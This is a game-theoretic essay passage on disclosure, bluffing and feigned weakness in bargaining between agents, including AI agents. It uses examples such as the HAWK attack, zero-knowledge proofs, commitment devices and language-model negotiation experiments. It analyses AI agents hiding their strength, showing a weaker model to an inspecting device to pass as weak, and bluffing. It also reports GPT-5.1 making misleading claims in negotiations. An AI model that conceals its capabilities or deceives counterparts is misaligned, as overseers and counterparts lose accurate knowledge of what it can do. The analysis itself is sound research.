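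Ben-Porath and colleagues trace the standard model of costly proof to Verrecchia (1983), who assumed that a sender can prove its exact type but has to pay to do so. Only types that gain enough from recognition then pay, and unraveling stops partway. Take the five types from 30 to 70, and suppose that any proof costs 12 units. In one equilibrium the types at 60 and 70 pay and the other three stay silent, so A puts a silent B at 40. The type at 50 could prove its strength, but it would end up with 50 − 12 = 38. (In another equilibrium it pays too, because silence then brings only 35.)

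In the game with 100 units and even odds, proving its strength raises a strong B's payoff from 60 to 70. If the proof uses up 15 of B's units, B would be left with only 55, so it fights instead. The fight wastes 20 units. A could prevent it with a binding promise to give B 6 units after a successful proof. B would then get 61 instead of 60, and A would get 24 instead of 20. A weak B could never collect the 6 units, because it couldn't complete the proof.

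### When B may have no proof to give

A strong B may also lack a usable proof. Its ability may have no quick test, or its model may run on hardware that A can't inspect. Economists use the term "Dye evidence" for cases where each type of B can either prove exactly what it is or prove nothing, and A doesn't know which. The term comes from a 1985 paper by Dye, whose analysis Jung and Kwon later corrected.

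Silence is then ambiguous, because some silent types have no proof and others have one but would rather not show it. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, only one estimate of a silent type's value fits this behaviour. It is the average value of all types that either have no proof or have a true value no higher than that estimate.

Suppose each of the five types has a proof with probability 0.75. If the types at 50, 60 and 70 show their proofs when they can, A's estimate of a silent B is

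(30 + 40 + 0.25 × (50 + 60 + 70)) / (1 + 1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 41.8.

A estimates a silent B at 41.8, so B is happy to stay silent if its type is 30 or 40. With full unraveling, A would have estimated those types at 30 and 40. B loses if its type is 70 and it has no proof, because A also estimates it at 41.8.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 units at q = 0.5, again assuming that a strong B has a proof with probability 0.75. In 1,000 such encounters, B is weak in 500, strong and proves it in 375, and strong but silent in 125. A therefore believes that a silent B is strong with probability 125/625, or 20%, and offers it 30. The 125 strong Bs without a proof refuse and fight.

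Even an unreliable way of proving strength helps a great deal here. It lowers the chance of conflict from 50% to 12.5%, and it raises A's expected payoff from 45 to 48.75 and a strong B's from 60 to 67.5.

### When more proof means more conflict

At q = 0.9 the same improvement can do harm. If no proof exists, A is more than 80% sure that B is strong, so it always offers 70 and there is never a fight.

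Suppose again that a strong B has a proof with probability 0.75 and uses it whenever it can. Out of 1,000 encounters, B proves its strength in 675, is strong but silent in 225, and is weak in 100. When B is silent, A's belief that B is strong drops to 225/325, or about 69%. That is below 80%, so A offers 30, and the rate of conflict rises from zero to 22.5%.

A does slightly better, expecting 31.75 instead of 30, because it no longer gives 70 to a weak B. A weak B now gets 30, and a strong B without a proof gets 60 instead of 70. Together, A and B lose 4.5 units on average.

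In another equilibrium, nobody proves anything. A then learns nothing from silence, keeps its belief at 90%, and concedes 70 to everyone. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe the same kind of equilibrium in a game where the receiver can only accept or reject. If the average type is good enough to accept, the best type gains nothing by proving how good it is.

The peaceful equilibrium is fragile if proving strength doesn't reduce B's payoff. A strong B then never does worse by showing a proof, and it does better if A treats silence as weakness, so a cautious B will show it. But A will keep offering 70 to a silent B only if no more than about 74% of the strong Bs with a proof show it. Peace would be more stable if proving strength slightly reduced B's payoff, because a B that expects 70 anyway would then have a reason to stay silent.

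The table shows what happens at q = 0.9 if a strong B proves its strength whenever it can.

| Chance that a strong B has a proof | A's belief after silence | A's offer after silence | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70 | 0% |
| 50% | 82% | 70 | 0% |
| 60% | 78% | 30 | 36% |
| 75% | 69% | 30 | 22.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 30 | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 30 | 0% |

Clifton warns of this kind of pattern. He argues that small improvements in disclosure and commitment could make conflict worse, even if perfect powers of both would remove the risk. His example is threats, which actors might make more often if others found them more credible. In the table's disclosure example, raising the chance of a proof from 50% to 60% takes the two sides from certain peace to a fight more than a third of the time, and only a perfect system restores certain peace. But this happens only if A was willing to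 concede at the start. At q = 0.5, every improvement reduces conflict.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines games in which the sender doesn't benefit from the receiver knowing everything. It finds that in some equilibria, a sender who can disclose evidence does worse than one who can't.

Time can have the same effect as better technology. In a model by Shin (2003) that Ben-Porath and colleagues discuss, a company's manager may obtain proof of a project's result at any of several dates. The manager announces successes at once and hides failures, so investors grow more pessimistic the longer they hear nothing. Suppose a strong B has a 50% chance each month of obtaining a proof and always shows it. A's belief that B is strong falls from 90% to 82% after one silent month and to 69% after two. A would still offer 70 after the first month, but not after the second.

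### Showing an attack gives it away

HAWK was a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which are used to check who sent a message. It was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two rounds of review by the US standards institute NIST. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that one researcher had developed with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at list prices.

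The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the grid of points HAWK relies on, halving the effective key length. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break.

Anthropic published the full method with demonstration code. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that this makes the attack very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see it recover keys. Publication also lets anyone use the attack.

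HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal. They could have kept it secure by doubling the size of its keys. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its co-designer Léo Ducas says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that a secure version isn't efficient enough to compete.

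The one-day gap makes the response look faster than it was, because Anthropic had shared the attack with the designers in June. Anthropic was also trying to get the weakness dealt with, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK. An agent that wanted to keep the attack as a bargaining threat would have seen the same events as a loss, because publication let others copy the attack and the withdrawal left little to use it on.

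B could have avoided the copying by forging signatures for freshly made HAWK-256 public keys that others sent it. This would have shown that B had an attack without revealing how the attack worked. But it would also have shown that HAWK was weak, and the designers could still have withdrawn the scheme.

Suppose a strong B in the 100-unit game can prove its strength only by showing an attack that A can then partly block. Showing the attack lowers B's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, which makes conflict worth 40 to each side. A now prefers fighting to conceding 70, so it offers 30. B refuses and fights, with an expected payoff of 40. If B had kept the attack secret and fought, its expected payoff would have been 60.

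A demonstration also gives away less when the secret would soon have come out anyway. Saarinen notes that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients, and Leiden University reports that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. An agent that reveals an attack others are about to find loses only a short lead. It can also still find other attacks after publishing one, so an agent with many attacks may be willing to reveal one.

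### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

B can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has an attack without revealing the method. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) did this for software flaws in *Cheesecloth*. An analyst who announces a flaw publicly may endanger the software's users, but if the analyst tells only the vendor, the vendor may ignore it. Their system lets the analyst prove that a program has a flaw without revealing the flaw or the input that triggers it. They tested it on well-known flaws in earlier versions of real software, including Heartbleed, which leaked private data from the encryption library OpenSSL.

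Google used the same idea for an attack that nobody can yet carry out. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (March 2026), Babbush and Neven announced two designs for breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. They estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine) could run them in a few minutes. Earlier estimates required about 20 times as many qubits. No such machine exists, so Google couldn't prove its claim by breaking a fresh key.

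Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how Google's proof works. Google wrote a public program that takes a secret quantum circuit (a list of operations) as input. The program simulates the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks each answer, and counts the qubits and operations. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the program finished without error and that the counts stayed below the published limits. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests less than once in 10^39 attempts. The program tests only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, but that step accounts for most of the computation.

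Bugs in Google's program let Trail of Bits, a security company, produce a valid-looking proof for a circuit that broke the rules. Google has fixed the bugs, which don't affect its scientific claims, but A still has to check the software behind a proof as well as the mathematics.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recounts that he had found the improved circuits a year earlier, and that he and his colleagues chose a zero-knowledge proof after others questioned whether they should publish. The secret lasted two months, until the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits with similar resource requirements at the start of June in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Earlier designs multiplied two numbers using a separate, resource-intensive inversion step. Schrottenloher's design multiplies them directly, which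 saves memory and operations. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers.

Gidney thinks such proofs are a poor way to share research, for reasons that also apply in bargaining. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Everyone also learns from the proof whom to coerce for the answer. He now favours open publication. But a negotiator may need the secret to last only until the deal is signed, and two months could be plenty for that.

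### When inspection reveals too much

Sometimes the same inspection reveals both B's strength and something B needs to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example adapted from work by Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and Country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. It also has a weak point at one of two sites, and Country 1 thinks both sites are equally likely.

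Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on either of Country 2's sites, whether or not there is a war. It gains if it attacks the vulnerable site but loses more if it attacks the other, so it won't attack on a guess. If Country 2 lets inspectors in to assess its army, they will also see which site is vulnerable.

In the 100-unit game at q = 0.5, suppose A gains 5 units and B loses 15 if a sneak attack succeeds, and A loses 8 if it attacks the wrong site. Without an inspection, A would have to guess the site, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5, so it doesn't try a sneak attack. If a strong B allows the inspection, A offers 70 and then attacks the weak point, leaving B with 55. B would get 60 by fighting, so it refuses the inspection. A therefore offers 30 to everyone, and there is a fight half the time, even though a strong B could have proved its strength.

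Clifton observes that unraveling works again if B can show its strength without revealing the secret, though he adds that limiting what an inspection reveals may be difficult. A zero-knowledge proof would let B do this if a computer can test the relevant strength. There may be no such test for an army, or for a company's whole stock of hardware and models.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

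DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let B reveal everything on condition that A can't misuse the information. Each player hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other devices before acting. A device reveals its owner's type only to players who submitted the agreed devices, and then carries out an agreed plan. If a player submits any other device, the other players' devices reveal nothing to that player and punish it.

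In the example, A's device would commit A to offering 70 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one, and to never attacking the weak point. B's device would reveal B's strength and the weak point's location only to A's device. A's expected payoff is then 50, while a strong B gets 70 and a weak B gets 30.

Neither side gains by switching to another device. If A switches, B's device reveals nothing and refuses every offer, so A has to fight and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. If B switches, A's device offers 30, so a strong B gets at most 60 and a weak B at most 30.

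DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this works very generally. Their result is a folk theorem, the name game theorists give to results showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. It covers every outcome that meets two conditions:

- The players could produce it with some joint plan based on their true types and a shared random signal.
- Each type of each player expects at least as much as it could secure for itself if the others punished it as hard as they could without revealing their own types to it.

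Such outcomes are exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the game with devices. Some of these equilibria therefore waste nothing, whatever the players' types are.

An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covers devices that can't verify types, so it also requires that no type would gain by claiming to be another. The outcome above fails this condition because a weak B would claim to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need the condition because their devices reveal the truth.

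A device that accepts only an exact copy of the agreed device would reject many harmless alternatives. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart would. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal. This makes them slightly exploitable, and a cheat can gain at most the largest payoff in the game times [(1 − ε)^−2 − 1]. With ε = 1% and a largest payoff of 100, that is about 2 units.

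Under one proposal, AI agents would keep their code from giving secrets away by placing copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and send out only what they had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal, since no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough to achieve it. Agents would still need a way to check that shared code is genuine. Neural networks trained by different developers might also be unable to understand each other's commitments.

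### If B can prove only lower limits

The theorem assumes that every type can prove exactly what it is, so a weak B would have to prove that it can't do something. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't work out what happens if B can prove only lower limits on its strength, so what follows is an inference from their model, not one of their results.

If a device could inspect everything B has and were certain to report any strength it found, the absence of a report would prove that B is weak. So if only lower limits on B's strength can be proved, B must be able to hide some of its strength from the device, for example by showing it the weaker of two models. A strong B can then use the agreed device and still pass for weak.

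Part of Forges' condition therefore applies again. A weak B still can't pass for strong, but the plan must not give a strong B any reason to pass for weak. Ben-Porath and colleagues state a similar rule for a principal who sets rewards in advance, which is that no type may prefer the outcome meant for another type if it could also present that type's best evidence.

In the war example, a strong B has no reason to stay silent, because it gets 70 by revealing its strength and would get only 30 by passing for weak. So the device can treat silence as weakness and still protect the vulnerable site.

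When B wants to seem weak, A does worse if B can prove only a lower limit on its strength. In the earlier example about restricting B's computing power, suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak. If B's exact strength could be proved, A would restrict only a strong B and lose 10 on average. With only a lower limit, a strong B would hide its better model to escape the restrictions, so A goes back to restricting B whether it is strong or weak, and loses 20.

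A can recover part of the difference by paying B to prove its strength. Suppose the restrictions reduce B's payoff by 10 units. A could make a binding promise to pay slightly more than 10 to any B that proves its strength and accepts the restrictions, and to leave any B that offers no proof unrestricted. A strong B would take the payment, and a weak B couldn't claim it. A would lose about 30 when B is strong and nothing when B is weak. If the two are equally likely, A's average loss is about 15. With those odds, this is better for A than restricting every B as long as the restrictions reduce B's payoff by less than 20.

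## Which bluffs about strength survive

An agent bluffs when it claims or implies more strength than it has. In the game with 100 units, a weak B that passed for strong would get 70 instead of 30. Whether the bluff works depends largely on what A can ask for in reply.

### Calling a bluff

Suppose B says it can break into A's network. A sets up a fresh copy and invites B to try. A strong B would accept, because success gets it 70 without a fight. A weak B has to refuse or fail, and A can ignore its excuses, because a strong B wouldn't need any. At even odds, A then offers 30, as it would have if B had said nothing.

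This reasoning depends on four conditions:

- There is a test that a strong B will pass and a weak B almost certainly won't.
- A strong B can take the test without giving up more than it gains.
- The test is worth its cost to A.
- A knows all this, and takes a refusal as a sign of weakness.

Suppose every B claims to be strong, and A can pay a fee to test the claim. At q = 0.5, testing raises A's expected payoff before the fee from 45 to 50, because A can make the right offer each time. A therefore tests if the fee is below 5 units and otherwise offers 30 to everyone, so the bluff fails in both cases.

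At q = 0.9, A would concede 70 without a test. Testing would save A 40 units in one case out of ten, or 4 units on average. If the fee is above 4 units, A doesn't test, and a weak B gets 70. A bluff is therefore safest when most agents who make the same claim are telling the truth.

### Threats too destructive to test

B may claim that it can shut down a country's power grid. A full demonstration would do the damage that the two sides are bargaining to avoid, so B would refuse to give one even if it had the ability. A therefore can't treat a refusal as evidence that B lacks it.

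B can still prove parts of the claim by attacking a replica of a control room, or by giving a zero-knowledge proof that it knows of a flaw in the control software. Suppose the attack takes five steps and B can safely demonstrate four. B can no longer bluff if it can't do any of those four, but it can still bluff if it lacks only the fifth, because it will pass every test A can set.

A bluff that nobody can expose may still gain B nothing. If A's estimate starts at q = 0.5 and A learns nothing new, A still offers 30. But partial proof can make the bluff work. If seeing four steps of the attack raises A's estimate to 0.85, A will concede 70 even to a B that can't finish the attack.

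### Willingness to fight

Some bluffs are about what B would do rather than what it can do. Suppose every B would win a fight 70% of the time, but the harm from fighting is 10 units for a determined B and 50 for a reluctant one. Conflict is then worth 60 to a determined B and 20 to a reluctant one, the same values as for the strong and weak types. B can't show which type it is by demonstrating its abilities, because both types have the same ones.

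B can send a costly signal by taking a risk. Suppose it can move its forces up to a border, which starts a fight by accident half the time. A determined B hardly minds, since it would get 60 from fighting anyway. At even odds, there is an equilibrium in which every determined B makes the move and so does one reluctant B in four:

1. In 1,000 encounters, 500 determined Bs and 125 reluctant ones move their forces. If there is no accident, A is 80% sure that it faces a determined B.
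2. At 80%, offering 70 and offering 30 are equally good for A. It offers 70 a quarter of the time.
3. A reluctant B that moves its forces gets 20 if there is an accident. Otherwise it gets 70 a quarter of the time and 30 the rest of the time, or 40 on average. Overall it expects 30, exactly what it would get by staying put.

Reluctant Bs therefore have no reason to bluff more or less often than this. If A always gave in to the move, the risk of an accident would have to be at least 80% to discourage reluctant Bs from bluffing. At that level of risk, the move would cause nearly as many fights as it was meant to prevent.

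If software agents were as transparent as DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices require, A could check B's willingness to fight by reading its code.

### Future abilities and numbers of copies

B may say that its next model, due in six months, will be able to break into A's network. B can't demonstrate this yet, because the model doesn't exist. B can show that its models have been improving quickly, but a weak B might have the same record and no successor in training.

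A can respond by making part of the deal depend on the outcome. It could promise 30 units now and another 40 if B passes an agreed test by a certain date. If the promise is binding, a truthful B expects 70 units and a bluffing B expects 30. The arrangement fails if B won't wait or doubts that A will deliver the other 40 later.

Claims about how many copies of a model are running are easier to test than they seem. Suppose B says it is running 1,000 copies, and A knows that one copy takes an hour to do a certain kind of task. A can send 1,000 fresh tasks of that kind at once. If B returns all the answers within the hour, it had the equivalent of at least 1,000 copies running.

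However, B may have rented the machines just for the test. If the hardware for one copy costs $5 an hour, running 1,000 copies costs $5,000 for an hour and about $44 million for a year. B can therefore still bluff about how long it can keep the copies running. A can make this bluff more expensive by repeating the test on dates that B can't predict.

### One success chosen from many

A single success in a fresh trial supports only the claim that the success rate is at least 5%, so B is bluffing if it presents that success as proof of reliability. A can ask for more trials. The bluff is harder to detect if B makes its attempts in private and chooses which result to show.

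Suppose a strong B succeeds at a task half the time and a weak B succeeds 5% of the time. B makes several attempts but can show A only one result, and either type will show a success if it has one. A knows how many attempts B made and initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| Private attempts | Strong B has a success | Weak B has a success | A's belief that B is strong after seeing a success | How often A can judge B's type correctly |
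|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 91% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 83% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 71% | 79.9% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 92% | 52% | 53.8% |

Allowing B a few private attempts helps A. A strong B will then probably succeed at least once, so a B that can show only a failure is probably weak. With many attempts, almost every weak B also succeeds at least once, so A learns almost nothing from seeing a success.

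Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, showed that when a party can prove only some of what it knows, limiting its choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative. According to Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Fishman and Hagerty also found that when the sender can show only one item, a larger pool of evidence can either help or hurt the reader. Under certain conditions, the information in that item eventually falls to zero as the pool grows.

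B gains most from bluffing when it hides how many of its attempts failed. In the 100-unit game, if A knows that B chose its success from four attempts, A's belief that B is strong is above 80%, so A offers 70. The 19% of weak Bs that succeed at least once in four attempts get the same offer. If A knows that B chose from ten attempts, it offers 30. But if B made 50 attempts and A thinks it made only one, A offers 70 to any B that shows a success, including 92% of the weak ones.

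If A can't supervise every attempt, it can ask for more results. In the model Farina and colleagues use, showing more items from a pool of a given size always makes the sender's disclosure more informative.

### How skeptical people are in experiments

So far, A has drawn the right conclusion from silence and from selected evidence. People in laboratory experiments often don't.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. The need for feedback is a problem for agents that meet only once, because the receiver has no chance to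 learn from earlier mistakes.

Farina and colleagues compared staying silent with selecting which evidence to show, in an experiment with 414 students in New York. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow, and drew balls from it marked A, B, C or D. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The receiver stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher that probability was. Depending on the session, the sender could show a maximum of either one or three balls, and drew either that many balls, 10 or 50.

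If the sender draws one ball and it is an A, the urn is red with probability 0.82, and receivers guessed the same on average when a sender with one ball showed an A. With 50 balls, a sender can almost always find an A in either urn, so an A from a fully selective sender implies a probability of about 0.50. Receivers lowered their average guess only to 0.64. Part of the difference was justified, because some senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow. But over all the messages in these sessions, receivers' guesses were still about 10 percentage points too high.

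Receivers made errors of a similar size, 10 to 15 points, when a sender who could have shown everything showed nothing. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common than silence, which senders with 10 or 50 balls almost never chose.

An error of this size could change the outcome of the 100-unit game. After a success chosen from ten attempts, A should be 71% sure that B is strong. In the sessions where senders showed one ball out of ten, receivers were about 12 points too optimistic on average. If A made the same error, it would be 83% sure and would offer 70, even though 40% of weak Bs have a success to show.

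Asking for more evidence helped only when the pool was small. Farina and colleagues measured how closely receivers' guesses matched the true colour, using a correlation that would be 1 if every guess were perfect. With 10 balls, raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the correlation was 0.23 when the limit was one and 0.15 when it was three, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Three demonstrations picked from a large hidden pool may therefore persuade A without giving it much information.

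Some senders were more honest than the theory predicts. In the sessions with three balls out of 50, about 17% of senders showed the best balls when the urn was red and often showed poor ones when it was yellow. They earned less than the selective majority, but their messages were more informative. A weak B with one-sided evidence couldn't copy them, because it would have no poor balls to show.

### Claims that a reader can check in part

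A bluffer usually both talks and shows evidence. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested this combination with 540 people at the University of Nottingham. The sender received two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. In one version, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted.

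With talk alone, receivers made the right decision 52% of the time, while rejecting every hand would have been right 56% of the time. When they could see one of the two cards, they were right 78% of the time if they chose the card themselves and 77% if the sender chose it.

Evidence helped, but it didn't make senders much more honest. They misreported 88% of bad hands when the receiver couldn't check anything, and about 80% when one card was open to inspection. They did have to lie more carefully, for example by showing the 9 from a hand of 9 and 1 and claiming that the other card was a 5.

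*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020), an earlier paper on the same version of the game, gives more detail about this bluff. Senders who claimed a good hand and could choose which card to show picked the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers then accepted 68% of the bad hands that contained a card of 7 or more. When receivers chose the card, they accepted only 44% of those hands, because they sometimes turned over the weak card and caught the lie.

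However, choosing the card didn't make receivers significantly better off overall. When they chose, they accepted 23% of the bad hands without a high card, compared with 14% when the sender chose. If the sender chooses and shows a middling card, the receiver can assume it is the best one in the hand.

When the sender chose which card to show, receivers would have been right 82% of the time if they had accepted a hand only when the sender called it good and the visible card was 7 or more. This simple rule would have earned them over 99% of what the best possible response to these senders would have earned. The equivalent for A is to decide in advance how strong a demonstration it needs, and to assume that whatever B didn't show is worse.

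### When bluffers don't all want to look strong

Skepticism is harder when A doesn't know which way B wants to mislead it. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) gives the example of a phone company that may be about to start making tablets. If the company is about to start, it wants its rival in the tablet market to believe that it isn't, and otherwise it wants the rival to waste money preparing for a new competitor. Each type wants to pass for the other, so the arrows in the masquerade relation form a loop.

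In the experiment, the sender saw two coloured cards and could show both, one or neither. Different games gave the sender different reasons to mislead the receiver, some with loops and some without. Senders with nothing to gain from passing for another type overwhelmingly showed both cards, while the others usually stayed vague. Receivers rarely believed anything the evidence ruled out. But they did worse in games with loops, where senders with a reason to mislead them tended to do better.

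Hagenbach and Perez-Richet explain most of this behaviour with a model in which players rule out clearly bad choices step by step. Receivers first discard whatever the evidence contradicts. Senders who want the receiver to know the truth then stop being vague, so receivers attribute vague messages to senders with something to hide. The model fits more than 96% of receivers' choices and 85% of senders' choices. But in cases where players could go wrong, the failure rate reached 33% at the fourth and deepest step. These failures matter for unraveling because it takes more steps of reasoning when there are more types.

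### Bargaining between language models

People already let AI agents bargain for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long trial at Anthropic in December 2025, in which Claude agents closed 186 deals for about 70 people, over goods worth more than $4,000 in total. A buyer's agent needs to know the most its client would pay, but the client loses if the seller's agent finds out.

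Erdogan and colleagues then tested ten language models in bargaining, trade and auctions, mostly against copies of themselves. In the bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged up to six messages about a price. The researchers told the agents either nothing about each other's figures, only whether a profitable deal existed, or the exact figures.

When both agents have exact figures, they have nothing left to bluff about, just as if unraveling had succeeded. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agents always reached a deal when they had exact figures, compared with 80% of the time when they knew only whether a deal was possible. But the deals became very lopsided. Their average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17 on a scale where an equal split scores 1. With exact figures, GPT-6 Sol agents' overall score improved from 0.71 to 0.83.

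In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price, and a buyer and seller could trade only if the buyer's price at least matched the seller's. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked. When they knew the others' exact values and costs, they achieved 64%, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and many profitable trades did not happen. Removing private information therefore doesn't guarantee efficient deals between these agents, even though it removes one of Fearon's reasons for conflict.

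The agents also made misleading claims, and their counterparts sometimes caught them. GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even split. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 said that no beneficial trade existed. A Gemini agent challenged this and secured the exchange with the largest possible total gain. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often such bluffs succeed.

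The researchers chose which figures to reveal at the start, and the agents could make any other claims but couldn't prove them. The experiment therefore doesn't test one-sided evidence. A direct test would give each agent a hidden strength and a tool that can certify that its strength is at least s, for any s up to the true value. Researchers could then measure how often weak agents still claim to be strong, and whether their counterparts ask for the certificate.

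## Pretended weakness and honest weakness that is not believed

A strong agent can feign weakness, the opposite of bluffing, by behaving as a weaker type would. A can expose a bluff by asking B to demonstrate the ability it claims, but this doesn't work for feigned weakness, because even a B that is telling the truth can't demonstrate that it has nothing in reserve.

### When it pays to seem weak

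One reason to seem weak is to avoid alarming others. Trager (2010) notes in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that states often build arms, change alliances or strike first when they come to see another state as hostile. An AI agent may hide its strength for the same reason, as the capable AIs in Mohseni's model do.

Another reason to pretend to be weak is to pay less. Suppose A and B split the cost of a job, 100 units, in proportion to the number of machines each has. If each has 50 machines, each pays 50. If B shows only 25 of its machines, its share falls to 33.

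A country may also face one adversary that would attack it for being weak and another that would attack before it became strong. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, finds that leaving both unsure of its strength can be an equilibrium, depending on how aggressive they are and how good their intelligence is.

Finally, a strong agent may want to hide its strength so that it can surprise its opponent in a fight. But when it is also bargaining, it will get better terms if the opponent knows how strong it is.

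### Slantchev's model

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* builds this conflict into a bargaining game. In the earlier games, B's chance of winning depended only on its type. Here it also depends on how well A prepares, and A prepares more if it thinks B is strong.

B knows its own type and demands a share of 100 units. If A accepts, B gets that share and A gets the rest. If A refuses, it decides whether to buy extra arms, and then they fight for the whole 100. Suppose fighting costs each side 10 units, arming costs A another 15, and B's chances of winning are as follows.

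| | A doesn't arm | A arms |
|---|---|---|
| B is strong | 80% | 50% |
| B is weak | 40% | 30% |

Arming is worth 30 units to A against a strong B and 10 against a weak one. If q is the probability that A assigns to B being strong after hearing the demand, A arms when 30q + 10(1 − q) is more than 15, which means when q is above 0.25. In general, if arming costs k and is worth b_s against a strong B and b_w against a weak one, the threshold is

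q* = (k − b_w) / (b_s − b_w).

Slantchev assumes that k lies between b_w and b_s, so A would arm if it knew B was strong but not if it knew B was weak.

A strong B expects 70 from fighting an unprepared A but only 40 from fighting a prepared one, so once a fight is certain, B wants A to think it is weak. During the bargaining, B wants A to think it is strong, because A will then accept larger demands. If A were sure that B was weak, A would expect 50 from fighting and accept a demand for up to 50. If A were sure that B was strong, A would arm, expect 25 from fighting, and accept a demand for up to 75. At exactly q = 0.25, A expects 40 from fighting whether it arms or not, so it accepts a demand for up to 60.

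Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. There is then an equilibrium in which a strong B sometimes passes for weak:

- A weak B always demands 60.
- A strong B demands 75 two-thirds of the time and 60 one-third of the time.
- A always accepts 60. It refuses 75 with probability 3/7, or about 43%, and then arms and fights.

Out of 1,000 Bs, 500 weak ones and about 167 strong ones demand 60, so after that demand A believes there is exactly a 25% chance that B is strong. A strong B expects 60 whether it demands 60 or 75, because 4/7 × 75 + 3/7 × 40 = 60. A weak B would expect only about 51 from demanding 75, because it would do worse in a fight. A refuses any demand between 60 and 75 as often as it refuses 75, so B gains nothing by asking for 70.

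The game has other equilibria, including some in which B always reveals its type and some in which a weak B bluffs. Slantchev says one reason to expect the feint instead of full revelation is that B gets a higher payoff from it. If the two types always made different demands here, a weak B would get only 50, and A would have to refuse 75 at least 45% of the time to stop a weak B from asking for it, so a strong B would get at most 59 on average. A does worse with the feint, getting 35 on average instead of 37.5, but the chance of a fight is 14% instead of at least 23%.

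### When strong agents feign most often

If p is the probability A starts with, and p is above the threshold, a strong B makes the weak type's demand with probability

(1 − p)q* / [p(1 − q*)].

The more likely A thinks strength is at the outset, the less often a strong B can get away with this. At p = 0.8, the rate falls from 33% to about 8%. (Slantchev's commentary states this relationship the other way round, but his formula gives a falling rate.)

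Feints become more common when arming is more expensive. Raising its cost from 15 to 18 in the example raises the threshold to 40% and doubles the rate of feints to 67%. Feints become less common when surprise is more valuable, because A has more to lose from being caught unprepared. A then arms on weaker suspicion, so B can feint less often. If a strong B would beat an unprepared A 90% of the time instead of 80%, the threshold falls to about 17% and the rate of feints to 20%.

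In a second version of the model, both sides choose how much effort to put into the fight, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Slantchev finds that a strong B still does better as A's estimate of B's strength falls, because A then makes less effort.

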